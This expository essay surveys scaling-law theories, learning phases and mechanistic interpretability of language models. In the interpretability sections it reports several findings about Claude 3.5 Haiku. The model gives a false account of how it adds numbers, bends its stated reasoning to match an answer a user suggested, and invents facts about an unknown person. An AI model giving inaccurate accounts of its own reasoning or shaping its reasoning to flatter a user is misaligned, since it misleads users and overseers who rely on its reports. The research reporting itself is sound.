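N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, so it serves as an estimate of the entropy of the text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the team's own model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

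L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered much of the data from one of the original paper's figures and found that the formula's published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla rises only slightly, to 1.97, but the part due to limited data falls from 0.16 to less than 0.08, and the estimated entropy rises by 0.13. Two versions of the formula can thus predict nearly the same loss while giving different estimates of how much each factor contributes to it.

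Like the rest of the recipe, N and D are causes by Woodward's standard, but the formula doesn't explain why the loss responds to them in this way. Hoffmann and colleagues got the exponents by fitting them to finished training runs, and nothing in the formula shows why the loss should fall as a power of N and D, or why the powers should be near a third. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in measurements before anyone could derive them from deeper principles. (The formula is also silent about particular abilities, some of which seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.)

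### Why the loss might follow a power law

"We still do not know," Simon and colleagues write about the origin of the power laws and their exponents. They list several candidates.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills in order of how often the text requires them. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(a+1), much as a few words are very common and most are rare. If the network has learned the first n skills, the loss from all the missing ones is proportional to about 1/nᵃ. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as 1/Nᵃ. When data are the limit, the network learns a skill only after enough examples, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the exponent for data should be

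b = a/(a + 1)

With the original Chinchilla value of a, this gives b = 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. With the refitted values it gives 0.26, but the measured exponent is 0.37. This simple version of the theory therefore looked better before the correction. It is also hard to test on real text, because nobody has a list of the skills that language requires.

Another proposal concerns the geometry of the data. If the inputs vary along d independent directions, a network with N parameters can divide them into roughly N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). Predictions improve as the regions shrink, but if d is large, the network needs many more parameters to shrink them much. Sharma and Kaplan derived an exponent a of about 4/d, so a = 0.34 would imply about twelve dimensions. However, researchers have to estimate d, for instance from a trained network's internal vectors.

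A third explanation depends on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. The features then overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves this interference. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that superposition can produce a power law even if the features' frequencies do not follow one, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026).

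Cagnetta and colleagues themselves start from the statistics of language, and they have made the most precise prediction so far. They argue that a network can use a word n tokens back only if it has seen enough text to distinguish the correlation between tokens that far apart from chance. They measured two properties of a body of text. The correlation between tokens falls with their distance as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as n^(−γ) when the context gets longer. Random error in a measured correlation shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens. The longest usable context n* is therefore the distance at which signal and error are about equal:

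(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), so n* grows as P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly makes good use of everything within this distance, the remaining loss depends mainly on how far back it can look. The reducible part of the loss then falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by OpenAI's models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the reducible loss by about 35% for the stories and 28% for the articles. The team trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the measured losses were consistent with both predictions. They hadn't adjusted any constant to make the curves fit.

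This is much closer to a causal explanation than a fitted curve is, but it has limits. The team estimated γ from the losses of trained networks because counting long sequences is not feasible. Several kinds of network gave similar values. The usable contexts in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens long. The theory covers the amount of data but not the number of parameters, and it assumes a network that learns quickly within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition, so the result depends on the network as well as the text.

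In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives scaling laws from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Under certain assumptions, the number of different words in a text then grows as a power of its length (Heaps' law), and so does part of the text's entropy (Hilberg's hypothesis). Limits on data, parameters and computing power then produce the scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues consider Dębowski's model of text highly stylised and doubt whether it captures dependencies between distant words.

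Several of these causes could operate together, since superposition concerns a network's width and the correlations are in its data. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) trained networks on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, and the loss still followed a power law. This result counts against any theory in which power laws in the text are essential.

### What a model learns first

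The loss averages over many kinds of prediction, so a smooth loss curve can hide the order in which a model learns them. Researchers can uncover part of this order by comparing the model with n-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it follows the words before it. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the example "that iguana". To estimate the probability of "iguana" after "that", a two-word model divides the number of times "that iguana" occurs in the text by the number of times "that" occurs. A five-word model does the same with the four preceding words.

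*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the predictions of 1,418 saved versions of models, taken at different points in training, with the frequencies of single words and of sequences of two to five words. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two designs other than the transformer. The test sentences did not occur in the training data. In every kind of model, the predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies. Their resemblance to two-word frequencies peaked next, followed by three, four and five words. The larger models' predictions later moved further away from the frequencies of short sequences than the smaller models' did.

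Michaelov and colleagues also tried to reproduce the models' predictions from a word's frequency, its five-word probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. Early in training, when the models had learned little beyond frequencies, these three quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the predictions. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. By then the largest models were starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests, so their advantage probably comes from something these simple measures miss.

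This order fits the theories above. Trott points out that a model that has learned nothing else does best by predicting common words such as "the". Correlations between distant words are weaker, so a network needs more text to detect them. The deep linear network also learned strong patterns before weak ones. Very different designs went through the same stages, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the decisive factor. But the evidence is correlational, and the models of the other two designs were small and had been trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

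The random starting parameters have a limited effect on a model's final predictions, at least in larger models. Trott reports that Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) compared models that had the same training data in the same order but different starting values. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged and finally converged again, though this last convergence was weaker in small models. Trott speculates that the models first learn the same simple word statistics and later a common account of language. Models can still make similar predictions through different mechanisms, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed.

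Trott and a colleague have linked one stage of learning to parts inside the model. They studied how models separate the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", an ability that began to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. At the same time, certain attention heads in the smallest model began to attend to the clarifying word ("marinated"). Ablating those heads made the model worse at the task, but only at checkpoints after the ability had appeared. The effect was weaker in larger models because other heads had similar functions.

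### Equal loss, different abilities

Even a complete explanation of the loss would not explain everything a model can do. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of statistical theory, shows that two models can have the same loss on new text and still behave differently. The researchers trained a transformer on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it would still follow the first, for example by adding bb.

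It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. The team also trained one network with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and another with examples that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. This is possible because every term in the loss formula contains p(x), so a string that never occurs in the text adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does with it. The ordinary network's partial success must therefore come from its inductive bias.

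Few strings in real text are impossible, but many are extremely rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, using a simplified kind of text. A model of this text can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but for long enough prompts there is always another model that assigns almost the same probabilities and gets the task wrong. The proof shows only that this second model exists, not that training would ever produce it. But it means that a low average loss can't by itself explain why a language model handles unusual requests well. Reizinger and colleagues add that two networks with identical outputs but different parameters may respond differently to further training.

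### Can anyone learn a language from its statistics?

Linguists disagree about what the success of language models shows. In 1957, Noam Chomsky argued that statistics could not capture grammar. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he expected a statistical model to treat them alike. Many linguists came to think that children can learn a language only because they are born with a Universal Grammar, which rules out most conceivable languages.

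Futrell and Mahowald argue that, given language models, this conclusion no longer seems necessary. They agree with Chomsky that a sentence's probability is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of two words in the same context. In one set of test sentences, GPT-2 always gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". After a singular subject, it gave the right verb the higher probability in 79% of cases, while people get about 85% of such sentences right.

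Futrell and Mahowald accept that every learner needs an inductive bias. But Wilson's argument shows that a soft preference can be enough, and a network's preferences need not be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald still consider innate grammar possible, but linguists can no longer infer it just from the fact that people learn to speak.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer the many critical commentaries on the article. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of text, whereas people have an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a learner trained on strings of words can still acquire a hierarchical system, just as children learn more than sounds from the sounds they hear. The experiment by Ahuja and colleagues supports this reply, because the networks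 followed the subject when word order pointed to another noun. Rawski and Heinz question the distinction between hard and soft constraints, because every learner can represent only a fixed range of rules. That is true, but Zhang's networks could represent far more rules than they needed, so this limit can't be the main reason they learned the rules they did.

Other critics argue that neural networks can learn almost any pattern, so their success with English is uninformative. Kallini and colleagues (2024), a team that included Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training small models on English and on "impossible" versions of it, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words, and in others they put the marker for a verb's number a fixed distance after the verb. Bowers and Mitchell conclude from the results that only two of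 the altered languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald say that all of them were, and that the models therefore have biases that suit human language, such as a preference for dependencies between nearby words.

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because randomly shuffling text raises its entropy, so a higher loss does not necessarily mean that the model has learned less of what there was to learn. Fixed rearrangements, which a reader could undo, avoid this problem. It is also unclear whether people would pass the critics' test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

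The critics' best argument is that language models learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, so they can't show that a child's experience is enough for a learner without innate grammar. Researchers have tried to close the gap by building grammatical structure into networks. Futrell and Mahowald report that this makes learning somewhat more efficient, but that the networks still need far more language than children do. The models do show that a general-purpose learner can acquire much of English grammar from a very large amount of text, but how children learn it from so much less remains unexplained.

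## What mechanisms have researchers found inside language models?

These theories of learning don't identify which parts of a trained network connect "letters" with "were". A standard experiment for finding those parts is activation patching, a systematic form of the overwriting test described earlier. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The letters that the postman dropped" and "The letter that the postman dropped", and save the activations. They then run the plural prompt again, but replace one attention head's output at "dropped" with its output from the singular prompt.

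To measure how much information about number the head carries, let Δ be log p(were) − log p(was). The effect of patching is

(Δ_plural − Δ_patched) / (Δ_plural − Δ_singular)

Suppose Δ is 3 for the plural prompt and −2 for the singular one. If patching one head lowers Δ from 3 to 0.5, the effect is 2.5/5, or one half. Repeating this for every head and every position in the text maps where the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural.

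Patching disturbs the network less than setting a head's output to zero, because the borrowed value is one the network produces on ordinary text. But patching only locates information, without showing how the head obtained the plural or what later layers compute from it. A small effect doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant, since other heads may do the same job.

### Induction heads

One of the first mechanisms worked out in detail was the induction head, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2021 and 2022. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Even a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward parts can predict that "Sally" comes next.

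When "Aunt Sally" appears in a prompt and "Aunt" appears again later, two attention heads together can predict "Sally". In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Aunt" that matches this record. The product q · k is therefore large at "Sally", so the head attends there and copies "Sally" into the prediction. The same two heads can complete a name that never occurred in training, because they compare tokens within the prompt and don't need a stored list of names.

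In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also get much better at using earlier text. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

### Superposition

An attention head is a large component that can do many unrelated jobs. Neurons are smaller, but many also respond to unrelated things. Superposition would explain this. In superposition, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons. Superposition may also explain the scaling law.

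A network with two neurons, for example, can store three features in these directions:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the neurons have the values (1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies these values by the feature's direction, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. This gives 1 for A. For B and C it gives −0.5, which becomes 0, so the layer has recovered all three features correctly from two numbers. If A and B are both present, the neurons have the values (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

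Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most subjects that people write about are like this. It also makes individual neurons misleading. In the example, the first neuron has a positive value for A and a negative one for both B and C, so it doesn't stand for any single feature. (Some researchers argued in 2026 that real neurons are easier to read than this suggests.)

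### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know in advance which directions a model uses, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations. If x is a vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and it is usually much longer than x. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

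‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of x. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few of them. Researchers usually fix the lengths of D's columns, because otherwise the network could shrink the second term by making f smaller and D larger.

The result depends on these choices. In the two-neuron example, the dictionary can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from A and B at a cost of 2λ. If it had a fourth entry pointing in exactly that direction, the cost would be only λ. When A and B occur together often enough, training therefore favours a separate entry for the combination, even if the model itself only uses A and B. A sparse autoencoder thus doesn't simply recover a list of features that already exists in the network. (Some practical tests of sparse autoencoders have also had negative results.)

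Some features are very specific. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reviews work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When the team set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can change what the model writes, but the intervention was too extreme to show how the model uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

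### Building an attribution graph

A list of features is not yet a mechanism, because it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by training a substitute for a model's feed-forward parts, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder copies the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder takes what goes into a feed-forward part and learns to produce what comes out. In layer l, it turns the residual stream x(l) into feature activations:

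a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features from this layer and all earlier ones then combine to imitate the feed-forward output y(l):

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

Training reduces the sum of ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² over all layers, plus the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · dᵢ · aᵢ)

where dᵢ is the overall size of feature i's output weights. Since tanh levels off at 1, this penalty roughly counts the strongly active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

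The team calls a model with these substitutes a replacement model. In tests that excluded easy tokens, the best replacement for a small 18-layer transformer chose the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each feed-forward output back in as an error term and hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

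With these corrections, a feature's contribution to a later feature is simply its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to one token of the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so software removes the least influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and test the resulting hypothesis by intervening on the original model.

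### A state capital and a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or identified the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

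The team tested the intermediate step in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland, noted which features represented California, and put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses the state to find the capital. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines the two-step method with a shortcut.

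More surprisingly for a model that writes one token at a time, Haiku activated features for possible rhymes before it began a line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before this second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect.

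In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it, such as "like" in the line about hunger. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, either the transcoder missed these features or the model didn't plan the word.

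### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two groups of features. One group estimates the size of the answer and produces a sum near 92. The other works on the last digits and includes features that act as a lookup table. One of these is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This method differs from the one children learn at school and from the one used by the small network in *Progress measures for grokking*.

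Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The features for the last digit of the sum became less active, while the estimate of its size barely changed. The model answered 98, whose last digit would be right if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The account is therefore right about the overall structure but doesn't predict every result.

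The lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and its last digit comes from adding 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

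The researchers also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, and it contained the same features when the prompt included the question about method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the explanation differs from the method because nothing in training required them to match. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because adding correctly reduced its prediction errors.

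A model's written reasoning can also depend on the answer a user suggests. In another experiment, Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. The model gave the cosine as about 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its calculation to fit. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

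### Languages and unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages. When the team replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's original language. The overlap was partial. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

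The team also found part of the mechanism by which the model decides whether to answer a question about a person. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with a user. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default ones. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for an unknown man, Michael Batkin, the model made up an answer about which sport he plays.

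This helps to explain a real mistake. Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model apparently could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. But most of these interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of this mechanism.

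### What the graphs leave out

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they described only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some failures come from the error terms, which affect other parts of the graph but which nobody can interpret or trace to a source. When a user asked Haiku, in scrambled letters, for malware, it refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell how the model had recognised the request.

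The method also doesn't explain attention, because it takes the attention weights from the original model and doesn't trace how they were computed. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the induction head attended to that name, which researchers had already worked out. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

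Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object more generally that researchers have to simplify a model before they can describe it, and that people may then mistake the researchers' concepts for the model's. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their own work. From samples of text, they first concluded that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct this because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete list exists for most features of language. They also looked for a general feature for writing the word "during" and found none that was active in all twelve test prompts.

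The interventions partly address this objection. If the labels had nothing to do with what the features do, replacing the Texas features with California's would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". But a label can be accurate enough for one prompt and still describe the feature badly in others.

### Networks built to be readable

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that the model did not need for a given task.

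One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needed two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the team extracted from ordinary transformers with the same loss.

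Gao and colleagues estimated that networks with such simple circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their work shows that training can produce a language model whose simple abilities people can follow, but the model doesn't compete with commercial ones, and its circuits may not match those in ordinary networks.

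### A workspace for reasoning

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that finds words a model may use in its reasoning without writing them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to the residual stream in one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

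J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the residual stream, l is the layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. Multiplying a vector in layer l by J(l), and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the current activations tend to make the model write, now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens.

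When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To test whether the model uses this "spider" representation, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

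They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a test on the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. Activation patching confirmed that the model used these values in those layers.

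The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionately large effect on reasoning. In one experiment, the team used a separate method to find the direction for each intermediate step, then split each direction into the part that the lens could describe and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variation, did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the rest from affecting the first part in later layers.

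Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialised brain processes run without our noticing, and a few results become available to all of them for reasoning and report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the control of posture and breathing as examples of the unnoticed processes. The analogy is partial, because the brain's workspace depends on loops between regions, while a transformer's layers run in one direction. The analogy has also led to a debate about consciousness, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache address in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The blog post *J-Space*, which tries the lens on an open model, concludes that the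 results don't settle the question.

The most important result for explaining fluent language comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that kept it in Spanish must have bypassed the workspace.

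They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on the questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less, and the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical. It did much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, so the workspace does matter for good writing. But much of the grammar and word choice that makes text fluent seems to lie outside the part of the network that the lens can read.

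The lens can also show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some of the processing that looks unreadable may therefore be a workspace that the lens doesn't capture.

### Which abilities have an explanation?

Researchers can explain almost completely how small networks do a few tasks, such as modular addition, repeating a name and closing a quotation. They can partly explain how models handle the sentence about the postman. Marks and colleagues (2024) traced subject-verb agreement across such clauses to small groups of features in two models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. In commercial models, researchers can partly explain how the model recalls some facts, plans some rhymes, adds two-digit numbers and declines to answer some questions.

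Researchers have no comparable explanation of how a model holds a fluent, open-ended conversation, including how it chooses what to say next in an unfamiliar discussion, keeps a long argument consistent or finds the right tone for a particular person. An attribution graph covers only one token. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, if the method works at all. At that rate, a 400-token reply would take 400 to 800 hours, not counting interventions. Even if every graph succeeded, the researcher would have explained only one reply and would still have to find out which of its mechanisms the model uses in other conversations.

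## Are the networks easier to read than researchers had believed?

Most methods behind these results avoid explaining a network in terms of its own neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. He thinks people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters.

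Cammarata helped build the view he now rejects. While at OpenAI, he co-wrote the paper that made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he started the company's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

If he is right, researchers can avoid both sparse autoencoders, whose results depend on their designers' choices, and the error terms in attribution graphs.

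### The neuron for cats and cars

A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014, is active both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, presented these as unrelated functions. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no feature the neuron could be detecting, so it must have come to respond to both by accident.

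Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron that had simply picked up cats and cars would not be expected to respond to flames or pool tables, so these examples are good evidence that the images have something in common for the network.

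The findings don't show that the V shape is all the neuron detects. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape connects them, Head Topics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. To measure how much the shape explains, researchers would have to compare the neuron's response to cats and cars with its response to equally sharp V shapes on other objects.

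Olah and Cammarata had also found a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next. They took this for superposition, with the network storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons. But superposition is useful only if a later layer reads the pattern and recovers the feature, as in the example of two neurons that store three features. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the car pattern, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

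Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural changes that researchers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, and he now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a large one separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the view that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, which would make the small versions the hardest to read.

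Cammarata's experiment is stronger evidence than reinterpreting existing pictures, because he changed the network and observed the effect. But he judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret. The result also may not apply to language models, because an image classifier has to distinguish far fewer things and may never be short enough of neurons for superposition to be useful.

### How a neuron might come to have several jobs

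Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron first learns to detect one thing, then related things, and then perhaps things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron, and not how it developed, might think the things it detects were unrelated.

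Superposition and recursive generalisation are opposing explanations of why a network learns to represent several things with the same neuron. Under superposition, they share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalisation they share it because they are similar. Knowing one thing a neuron represents therefore gives a researcher a clue to the others under recursive generalisation, but not under superposition.

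A critic could object that a determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata's view makes this risk worse. He holds that polysemanticity is often more a fact about the observer than about the neuron, according to passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a blog post on the essay. If an unexplained neuron always means that nobody has found the right concept yet, no neuron can count as evidence against his view. A fair test would include random collections of text and measure how often people find a theme in those too.

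Some of his examples are hard to dismiss in this way. In one large language model, he found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters from web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both turned out to contain "pr" words. He couldn't have imagined the connection when he first saw the text, because it wasn't visible to him until he decoded or translated it.

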